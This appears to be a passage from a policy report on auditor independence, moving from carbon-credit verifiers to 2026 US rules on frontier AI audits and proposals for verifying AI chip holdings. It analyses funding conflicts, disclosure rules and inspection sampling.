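Verra also suspended four audit firms in 2025. It had rejected 37 Chinese rice projects that the firms had audited, and asked them to explain what had gone wrong and how they would prevent it from happening again. Verra judged their answers inadequate. ESG Post's *Verra suspends four audit firms over flawed carbon projects in China* names the firms as China Classification Society Certification Company, China Quality Certification Centre, CTI Certification and TÜV Nord Cert.

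TÜV Nord had earned the best grade in both CDM ratings some 15 years earlier. The ratings may have been right at the time, since a firm's staff, clients and types of project can all change over such a period. Still, the case is a reason to look for recent results on similar projects instead of relying on a firm's general reputation.

The suspensions covered farming, forestry and other land-use projects. Projects waiting for a decision had to hire another auditor and obtain a new audit, though Verra promised them extra time in *Suspension of VVBs Involved in Rice Cultivation Projects in China*. The suspended auditors could return once they had resolved Verra's findings and met its conditions for reinstatement, just as firms suspended under the CDM could expect to resume work if they made the required corrections.

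Verra has its own conflict of interest as a reviewer. Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that registries' fees rise with the number of credits under a published formula, and that developers could move to another registry if one became known as strict. If a registry charged 20 cents a credit, refusing a million credits would cost it $200,000. Verra gave up such fees when it rejected the rice projects, so the conflict doesn't always determine its decisions. A registry could remove the fee incentive by charging the same rate for a review whether or not it approves the credits.

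Outsiders could partly compensate for a lenient registry by comparing a verifier's results across several registries. The ICVCM found about 80 verifiers across 14 crediting programmes, but only 11 worked under five or more programmes. The working group wants registries to report verifiers' performance in a standard format, without a "name and shame" approach except in cases of fraud. Anonymous figures would help assess a registry's oversight, but a buyer couldn't use them to judge the firm that signed a particular report.

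### Whether credit ratings fill the gap

Some in the market say the argument about auditors is out of date because buyers can now consult carbon credit ratings. These ratings grade each project's risk on a sliding scale, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*. This improves on a yes-or-no opinion because a buyer that thinks only half of a project's credits are real can buy two for each tonne it wants to offset, or look elsewhere.

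It still matters who pays for a rating. An agency that sells its research to buyers has less reason to flatter developers than one that developers hire. Bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings, and the record there shows that this can lead to inflated ratings. A rating also depends on the data behind it. Raters can use satellite images to check whether a forest is still standing, but if they rely on a developer's survey of how often families use their cookstoves, they may repeat an error that the auditor missed.

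The ICVCM's working group regarded ratings as a complement to accredited verification, not a substitute. Buyers can test ratings much as they would test verifiers' approvals, by checking how often highly rated projects later lose credits and how often rating agencies disagree about the same project. Agreement between two agencies is stronger evidence if they collected their data separately.

### Signs that an approval may be weak

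A buyer or regulator usually can't repeat the verifier's work, but some warning signs are visible without a site visit. One is near-universal approval in a market where there is independent reason to think that many claims are false, as there is for cookstove credits. A high approval rate isn't suspicious on its own, because the strict verifiers described earlier would approve 92% of claims in a market where 10% are unsound. They would approve only 36% in a market where 80% are unsound. Buyers and regulators can learn more by asking a verifier how many jobs it started, how many ended without an approval, and by how much it reduced the claims it did approve.

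Results that cluster just inside a limit, like the particulate readings in Gujarat, are another sign. In a credit project, the limit may be the rate of return above which the investment would count as profitable without credits. Schneider and Mohr describe Chinese hydropower projects whose developers assumed that the grid would receive 20–25% less electricity than the plants generated.

Suppose a dam costs $100 million and would earn $10 million a year, a simple return of 10%, which is above the 8% limit for credits. Assuming 22% lower sales, with no change in costs, reduces the return to 7.8%, so the project appears to need credits. One such result proves nothing, but if a verifier's clients report many returns of 7.5–8% and hardly any of 8–8.5%, somebody should check the clients' assumptions. Even that pattern wouldn't prove false reporting, because it could have an innocent explanation.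 For example, developers may not apply for credits when a project's return is above the limit.

A fee below the cost of the work is often the easiest warning sign to check, if the developer will disclose the fee. The ICVCM's working group recommended that registries publish how much work they expect an audit to take, such as a range of auditor-days, to discourage underpaid and understaffed audits. If a project needs 12 auditor-days at $800 a day and $3,000 of travel, a proper audit costs $12,600. An auditor charging $8,000 must be skipping work, accepting a loss to win later contracts, or expecting to earn the difference from other services. A fee well above $12,600 isn't reassuring by itself, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can pay extra for a lenient one.

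## Finding out who pays AI auditors under the rules of 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, claim to manage the dangers of those models, but outsiders can seldom check. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on who may audit such claims, and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that promises outside audits. Only Illinois requires an audit by law, and it lets the developer choose and pay the auditor.

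| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who approves the auditor | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer may pay | Nobody | Not specified, so the developer can switch |
| California SB 813 | Company that wants an assessment | That company may pay, at market rates | State agency | State agency can end its official status |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified | Client may pay "reasonable compensation" | State agency registers it | State agency can strike it off the register |
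| White House accord | Company | Not specified | Nobody | Not specified |

Where nothing specifies who pays, the company that hires the auditor will presumably do so.

### The audit that Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit whether they follow the act's safety rules. These developers are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must, for example, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison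 of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. These rules stop an auditor from owning the client's shares or earning a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire someone else the following year. If an auditor charges $2 million a year whatever it finds, and expects to keep the client for five more years, a critical report could still cost it $10 million in future fees.

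The act has fewer safeguards than the EU's rules for emissions verifiers. It doesn't require accreditation or rotation, ban auditors from consulting for their clients, or limit when they can take jobs with them. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may fill some of these gaps. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that the field has no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, so auditors and their clients will have considerable room to interpret the phrase.

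The act relies more on disclosure. The auditor's report must name the people who did the work, describe how the firm manages conflicts of interest, and disclose any that its staff have. The lead auditor must sign the report, a requirement that Brundage and colleagues say has improved results in financial auditing. The report doesn't have to include the auditor's fee or any other services the auditor sells to the developer, the facts a reader would most need to judge the auditor's incentives.

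Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact that version too. A separate clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

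Auditors have a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These limits may be sensible for secret files, but they make it harder for a second auditor to repeat the work.

The act penalizes only the developer, by up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An auditor that approves a false claim faces no penalty under the act, although other laws might apply. A developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own safety plan, so it also has a legal reason to prefer a lenient auditor, whose report is less likely to help the attorney general prove a case.

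### California's rules for auditors nobody has to hire

California regulates AI auditors without requiring developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills together in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The first creates an official status for auditors called "independent verification organization". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for this status, and the procedures for suspending or ending it, by January 2028. Grounds for losing the status will include conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports.

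These organisations may accept payment from the company they assess at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Market rates are a weak safeguard if they are too low, as they were in Gujarat.

The law also gives companies a reason to buy an assessment. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. It could help either the company or the person suing, depending on its result. Because assessments are voluntary, companies that expect a bad result can choose not to commission one.

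Each verification organisation must report every year any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. An organisation that had earned half its income from the same developer since its first application would have no change to report. The agency could close this gap by requiring every applicant to disclose what share of its income comes from each client and to update the figures each year.

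The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help write the standards. The engineers know the technology, but their employers may later become the auditors' clients.

The second law creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the AI controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). "State law" presumably means California's, so a firm that only does the audits Illinois requires may not have to register.

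The register comes with more specific independence rules than those in Illinois:

- An auditor must refuse work if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a tie.
- It can't audit a system or control that it materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
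- A person who left the client within the past 12 months can't audit matters for which they had material responsibility there.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature dropped this. An auditor can therefore accept a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, provided they didn't discuss the job during the audit. The first rule exempts the audit fee, so clients can still pay their auditors.

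Registration also requires less than accreditation. Auditors must describe their methods and list any accreditations they hold, but the law doesn't require the agency to test their competence or watch them work. The agency can adopt further standards, and it must state publicly that registration isn't an endorsement. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence standards instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

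Under AB 1405, an audit firm can't stop its employees from reporting its violations or punish them for doing so. Employees are more likely than an outside inspector to know that a manager softened a finding to keep a client. The Illinois act protects staff at AI developers, but not at audit firms.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an early version of the bill. They argued that the state was imposing audits before comprehensive standards and qualified auditors existed, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final laws partly meet this objection by starting the register in 2029 and not requiring companies to hire an auditor.

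### Voluntary audits and the EU's code

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and report the results to an independent committee of its board.

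The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) doesn't define "independent" or specify who pays the auditor. It also doesn't mention auditor rotation, other business with the client, publication of findings or penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards and best practices themselves.

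Under the accord, the board committee oversees the controls, receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Giving the committee the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor could make the auditor more independent, although the committee would still be part of the client company. Without that power, these decisions may fall to the executives whose controls the auditor is checking. US law already gives audit committees of listed companies this power over financial auditors.

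The accord probably can't replace the audit in Illinois. The state lets developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal measure requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't require anything. Its signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

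Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could notice what an annual audit would miss, such as managers cutting a safety test short to meet a release date. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to adopt the staff's view of problems. Before relying on their opinion, a regulator would need to know who pays them, who can end their access, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission.

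In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model's release. Signing is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories who follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and Chinese AI companies had not.

The code's requirement applies only if the developer can find a qualified evaluator. This exception is reasonable while there are so few qualified evaluators, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered too little money or access. A regulator could ask any developer that relies on the exception to show which evaluators it approached and what terms it offered.

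### How evaluators depend on money and access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators are partly describing their own position. AVERI, a research institute that promotes such audits, led the work, and the authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test AI models. The paper reports that evaluators are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. These organisations could gain work if audits became compulsory, so their case for more auditing deserves some caution. Their criticism of client payment is harder to explain by self-interest, since some evaluators take that money.

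The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff. The government funds it with £66 million a year, so its staff don't need developers' fees to keep their jobs.

But an evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for access. Developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily, and an evaluator needs their cooperation to test the next model before its release. According to Brundage and colleagues, this can implicitly pressure evaluators to avoid findings or disclosures that might jeopardize their future access. A charity-funded evaluator that loses access may also lose its donors if they were paying it to test new models. Replacing the developer's money solves only part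 of the problem unless the evaluator also has a right of access, as auditors in Illinois will.

Outsiders usually can't see the terms of these arrangements. Developers and evaluators negotiate each contract separately and keep it confidential, and some developers don't disclose who the evaluators were. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that each evaluation come with a standard summary of how the evaluator was selected, what conflicts it had, how its pay and incentives worked, and what access and resources it received. Readers could then tell whether a regulator assigned the evaluator for a flat fee or the developer picked it. Disclosure would be less useful if every client chose its own evaluator, and Bazerman's testimony on financial auditing suggests that readers would make too little allowance for the bias.

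Evaluators have begun to set common rules. Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, payment shouldn't depend on results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

### Proposals to make AI auditors more independent

Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Frontier AI may have too few companies for an auditor to stay within these limits. If an auditor earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies that signed the accord, each would provide 16.7%. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit.

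The paper suggests that AI auditing may need a higher limit. A higher limit would be easier to meet, but it would also permit more of the dependence the rule is meant to prevent. The paper also mentions that auditors could instead take on smaller AI companies as clients or do other kinds of work. This would give them more income to fall back on if they lost a large developer.

Individual experts have financial ties too. Many own shares in frontier developers, and those who have left a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave too few qualified auditors. Under the paper's compromise, lead auditors may not hold shares directly in the company they audit, while other team members must disclose theirs. Someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task on an audit of that company but not lead it.

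The paper also proposes waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, limits on selling other services, and standard contract terms to make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. It recommends an oversight body like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Even so, the paper did not treat these safeguards as a substitute for changing who pays, and it called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. But Illinois and California have since passed laws that expressly allow the company under audit to pay its auditor.

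The paper lists several alternatives but recommends none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. One is to have insurers pay the auditors. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money, so it has a reason to want a strict auditor. But its loss is capped at the policy limit, so it may pay for less checking than the public would want. If a policy covers $500 million and an accident causes $5 billion of damage, the insurer bears only a tenth of the loss.

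Business customers could pay instead. A hospital or bank that relies on a model would want an accurate audit, but each customer would save money by waiting for another to pay for it.

A fee pool run by a regulator would be closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. Illinois's act already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. The legislature could add audit fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditors. If eight developers qualified and an audit cost $2 million on average, the state would need to collect $16 million a year.

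Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene its founding members to start it. But if developers also controlled which auditors the fund hired, they would all have reason to prefer lenient ones, so the fund would need managers whom developers couldn't dismiss.

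### The case for letting developers pay

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can help developers by building confidence in their safety claims, using methods independent of their own, and supplementing their expertise. It supports them "where appropriate", which leaves developers considerable discretion.

The simplest argument for having developers pay for audits is that they profit from the models and can afford it. Otherwise taxpayers or charities would have to pay, and Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic funding as unpredictable and insufficient. Developers can also pay enough to attract scarce experts, and they may show more of their confidential work to a firm they have chosen and trust.

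The arguments about cost and expertise support making developers fund audits, but not letting each developer choose its own auditor. A pool would collect money from the same companies and could pay the same salaries. Access is a better argument for giving developers some choice, although a law can require them to open their files, as Illinois's does.

Security is the strongest reason to give developers a say in who audits them. If an auditor leaks a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), nobody can reliably get every copy back. A regulator could let developers object to an assigned auditor on specific security grounds and have someone else decide whether the objection is valid. An unrestricted veto would let developers reject auditors for being strict.

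The shortage of auditors also weakens the case for random assignment, but doesn't remove it. If only three firms were qualified, a developer could easily guess which one might audit it next, but it still couldn't choose or dismiss the firm.

### Whether these audits cover computing power

These audits mostly cover safety practices and models, and rarely chips or data centres. Under the Illinois act, computing power mainly determines which developers need an audit. Computation used for the original training and for later changes such as fine-tuning counts toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

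The act doesn't provide for an auditor to check companies that claim to be below this threshold. If a company used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train its only large model but counted 0.9 × 10²⁶, it wouldn't hire an auditor who could find the mistake. Large developers must also file an annual disclosure statement with the state, but the act requires it to cover matters such as ownership and contact details, not chips. The state agency can ask for more information.

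California's two laws don't mention chip counts, and the accord's audits cover each company's controls on its models, even though one signatory, Nvidia, designs AI chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making computing hardware one of the three main parts of an audit, along with digital systems and governance, and letting auditors see how a developer allocates its computing power. An auditor could then check whether a safety team received the computing time the company had promised, or look for a large training run that the company hadn't disclosed. But an auditor who had only the developer's own records might miss a run that the developer had left out of them.

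## Testing whether auditors of AI compute would face the same incentives

Current audits of AI developers rarely cover chips, but researchers have proposed checks that would count and locate them. In a compute declaration, a firm or state lists the AI chips and data centres it holds and, in some proposals, describes how it uses them.

A firm or state could gain by declaring more AI chips than it has, or fewer. US export controls restrict where advanced AI chips may go, so a buyer that has secretly resold its chips to China gains by claiming it still has them. Under an international agreement that capped computing power, a firm or state would gain by leaving chips out of its declaration. An auditor can catch the first kind of false declaration by looking for the declared chips, but catching the second requires finding undeclared ones.

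### What an auditor would check

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The auditor could first trace a random sample of chips from the maker to the data centre through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. Because a client can forge documents, the auditor would also need to visit the data centre, count the chips, and compare a sample of serial numbers with the records of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

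Serial-number stickers can be moved from one machine to another, so the auditor should also test whether the equipment works. A stronger test is to power on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

The same key makes it possible to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative because the operator can delay it. The method works only once the chip is running and connected, so it would miss chips diverted on the way to the data centre.

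Power use provides a rough check on capacity. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site drawing 70 megawatts could be running 50,000 chips. A firm that declares 30,000 there should have to explain what else uses the power. The estimate is less exact if the site mixes old and new chips or also houses ordinary servers.

Checking how a firm uses its chips is harder. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, calculate each customer's use as follows:

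computation = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation the total is 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold in the Illinois audit law, while at 38% it is 0.98 × 10²⁶, just below. If nobody measured utilisation, the provider could use a default figure or infer one from power use, and a client near the threshold would want the lower figure.

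A second party could recheck some of an auditor's work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes rerunning declared workloads to check that the declarations are accurate.

### Whether anyone already pays for such audits

Based on public documents, no export licence appears to require a firm to pay an outside auditor to check its chip holdings. Avellar and Grunewald report that no system exists for accrediting such auditors.

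The closest requirement to a compute audit is in a January 2026 rule on exports of certain chips to China. A qualified outside laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States and confirm that the chips have the capabilities stated in the licence application (Federal Register, 2026). The laboratory therefore does not check how many chips the buyer holds a year later.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, relevant expertise, and no financial stake in the final recipient to qualify as independent. These requirements do not address its relationship with the exporter, which presumably hires it and can choose another laboratory for the next shipment.

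Other rules rely mainly on companies' own records. One BIS programme required approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under the new rule, chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips without a licence in five countries with a high risk of diversion, but they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

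US agreements to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also include security and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. No requirement for paid outside audits appears to have been made public for these agreements either.

A US criminal case shows how a client might deceive an auditor. The Justice Department accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting hundreds of servers to Chinese customers, and of forging documents and staging fake equipment to pass inventory audits. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that the men set up replicas in a warehouse for an internal audit, then used them again for a Commerce Department inspector after swapping labels and serial numbers with heat guns.

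Prosecutors also allege that an internal auditor missed a separate inspection because he was enjoying entertainment that the front company paid for. No court has tested these allegations, and none of the checks involved a paid outside verifier. But an outside verifier could be shown the same fake servers and offered the same hospitality.

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a for-profit auditor accredited by BIS, which would also approve the auditor's plan for each job. Candidates include the Big Four accounting firms and certification companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV. Some of these companies have worked in carbon markets, where the Clean Development Mechanism's Board suspended SGS and TÜV SÜD.

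The proposal estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each. A million chips would cost about $50 billion, so the price of an honest audit would hardly matter to a buyer.

Grunewald treats the estimate as an upper limit, because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. Gujarat's auditors cut costs by skipping the readings. If importers choose the auditor, BIS would have to check that a low bid came from a better method of inspection.

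### Where counting helps and where judgement remains

| Feature | Emissions | Compute declaration |
|---|---|---|
| What a second team can recheck | Fuel, meters and calculations, but not a credit project's baseline | Chips, serial numbers and power use |
| Outside records | Fuel invoices, but none that can settle a baseline | Sales, shipping and power records |
| Where judgement matters most | Additionality and baselines | Utilisation, links between sites, customers' ownership |
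| Number of clients | About 800 reporting entities in California alone | Possibly a handful, if the rules cover only the largest developers |
| Access for a second team | Possible, though remote sites cost more | Limited by trade secrets and national security |
| Typical omission | A fuel or chimney at a known plant | A hall, or an entire site |
| Interest of the state that accredits the auditor | Usually indirect | Direct, if an agreement limits that state's computing power |

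Most of these entries are inferences from how the two kinds of audit work, since no study has compared them. The clearest advantage of auditing compute is that chips can be counted. If an auditor says that a hall contains 2,000 chips, someone else who counts 1,500 can prove the auditor wrong, but nobody can check in this way an auditor's claim that a forest's owner would otherwise have cut down the trees.

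Counting chips also leaves less room for self-serving bias. A false count is more likely to come from carelessness or deliberate misreporting, which payment reforms should deter more easily.

Outside records make a false count harder to hide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry of chip production and sales. Inspectors would compare its entries with factory logs, customs documents and the purchases of large users. A firm that persuaded its auditor to approve a false figure would also need matching records from the chip maker and the shipper.

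But an auditor must be able to see those records and understand what they measure. US export licensing records are normally confidential. In November 2026 a congressional committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies over six months, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. It was unclear how many had shipped, so an auditor who treated approvals as deliveries could expect far more chips than a company had received.

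Some rules depend on judgement even when everyone agrees on the number of chips. The November 2026 export rule requires a licence if a data centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones.

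Suppose an operator rents 500 of these chips to the same Chinese company at each of two sites. It needs a licence only if the sites are linked, because then the total of 1,000 is over the limit. Katten explains that linked sites include those that share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole, so whether a licence is needed could depend on how closely the two networks work together. An operator that chose and paid the auditor would have a reason to prefer one who regarded the sites as separate.

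### Few clients and restricted access

The 1/n threshold is 25% for an auditor with four equal clients and 2.5% for one with 40. An agreement covering only the largest AI developers would leave auditors with few clients and a high threshold. Export audits would cover every importer of the controlled chips, so an auditor could have many more clients.

Hiring a large firm with other business helps only if exposure would put that other business at risk. Suppose chip audits bring in 4% of a certification company's profit, divided equally among four clients, so refusing one client's declaration costs the company 1% of its profit. If exposure would destroy the whole company, refusing is more profitable when the chance of exposure is above 1%. If exposure would only end the company's accreditation for chip audits, it would lose 4% of its profit, and the threshold rises to 25%, the same as for a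 firm with only those four clients.

The value of the chips also makes bribery more tempting, and assigning auditors at random wouldn't remove that temptation. Grunewald's figures imply a price of about $50,000 a chip, so 1,000 diverted chips would be worth $50 million. A client willing to give up 1% of that could offer the auditor $500,000, compared with about $3,000 for the inspection.

Secrecy makes it harder to send in a second team. A data centre may contain confidential chip designs or the weights of an unreleased model, and its owner can argue that each extra visitor raises the risk of a leak. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their monitoring equipment. Limiting what inspectors see protects secrets without weakening the sample,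 as long as the inspectors choose the racks.

Avellar and Grunewald describe another check that requires no visit. BIS would pick a serial number at random and ask the chip's owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to bring the chip back from another country. Staff there would have to test the chip, because the owner could put that serial number on a different chip.

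The burden on the owner should be small, since data centres already remove faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. Random return requests could therefore serve some of the purpose of Gujarat's back-checks without a second team entering the building.

Timing how quickly chips reply to servers could do the same, but it matters who runs the servers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip makers set them up. They warn that anyone who gains control of a server could falsify the timings. A chip maker also has a conflict of interest because it earns more when it sells more chips. A regulator could reduce this problem by running some of the servers itself.

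A regulator can also penalise secrecy. Katten reports that under the November rule, if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. An audit scheme could likewise count any hall that inspectors can't enter as misreported, unless an independent body accepts the reason.

Public inspectors would need enough staff to follow up. BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald, and makes about 1,500 checks on end users a year across all controlled goods. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that BIS's data on these checks were incomplete and that its staff hadn't submitted evidence from inspections for supervisors to review (Commerce OIG, 2026).

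A second report a month later, Commerce OIG (2026), covered checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong. It found that BIS managers didn't ensure that staff had carried out the open checks it reviewed, and didn't use completed checks effectively to hold potential violators accountable. BIS agreed to the recommended improvements. A paid auditor who knew that the second inspector was this overstretched would expect exposure to be unlikely.

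### When the host state gains from a false declaration

The country where a data centre is located may accredit the centre's auditor, as EU countries accredit emissions verifiers. This would create a conflict of interest that changing who pays the auditor can't remove. Suppose an agreement limits a country to one million advanced chips and its firms hold 1.1 million. An auditor who reports the true figure reveals a breach by the country whose government controls the auditor's accreditation.

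In the earlier calculation, an auditor that refused to approve a false declaration lost one client. If the state responds by withdrawing the auditor's accreditation, the auditor loses all its clients in that country. An auditor with four clients there and none elsewhere would lose its whole business whether it refused or was exposed after approving, so approving the declaration pays unless exposure is certain. Paying the auditor from a common pool wouldn't change this if the same state could remove the auditor from the pool.

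The state could weaken an audit without openly threatening anyone. It could accredit a domestic firm that already works for the government, set a generous default for utilisation, or classify a data centre as a military site that auditors can't enter. These possibilities are inferred from the state's interest, because no compute treaty exists under which anyone could have observed them.

Export controls can create a milder version of the same conflict. The Commerce Department announced in the November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond by restricting imports from those countries or tightening limits on chip exports to them. This gives a host government a reason to stop smuggling, but perhaps also not to publicise the smuggling its auditors find. The United States could reduce this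 second incentive by promising not to treat violations as evidence of tolerance if the government finds and reports them itself.

Host states have also begun to collect information. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures could help an auditor, and nothing suggests that Malaysia intends to understate them. An outsider would still be safer comparing them with the exporting country's records, because a mistake or falsehood would then have to appear in both to go unnoticed.

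EU countries deal with a similar risk by having accreditation bodies review one another. This would be harder under a compute agreement, because reviewers from a rival state could have a reason to find fault, and reviewers from an allied state might prefer not to embarrass their ally.

### What re-inspecting ten halls can find

Suppose a firm declares 50 data halls (rooms of servers) and misreports the number of chips in five of them. Its auditor approves the declaration. An independent team then picks ten halls at random and recounts the chips.

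The chance that all ten are accurate is 45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41, or 31%. The team therefore has a 69% chance of finding at least one false figure, provided it recognises every false figure it sees. This is well above the 25% threshold for an auditor with four equal clients, so approving the declaration wouldn't be profitable if exposure would end the auditor's business.

| Misreported halls out of 50 | Chance that a sample of 10 includes at least one |
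|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

As the first row shows, a firm can reduce the chance of exposure to 20% by putting all its false figures in one hall, which would make approval profitable for the auditor again. Inspecting 13 halls instead of ten would raise the chance to 26%, just enough to deter the auditor.

Fake servers would also make re-inspection less effective. If the second team recognised a false hall only half the time, its chance of exposing a firm with five of them would fall from 69% to 42%. That would still deter an auditor who expected to lose everything. But if exposure would cost the auditor only half its business, deterrence would require a 50% chance of exposure, so approving the firm would be profitable. The second team should therefore test the machines as well as read their labels.

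A regulator may want to inspect large halls more often, since they could hide more chips. Grunewald's estimate makes the same assumption about large sites. This works for export controls, where a firm claims to have chips that it has sold. Under a cap, however, a firm understates its holdings, and a hall that it falsely declares small would receive fewer inspections. The regulator could avoid this by weighting the sample by floor area or power supply, which would be harder to disguise than the number of chips.

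### Halls missing from the list

Now suppose the firm has 55 halls but declares only 50, and its claims about those 50 are accurate. The second team could inspect all 50 and find nothing wrong. The auditor's opinion on each hall would be correct, but the declared number of halls would still be 9% too low. Even an honest auditor would miss the other five halls if it drew its sample from the firm's list.

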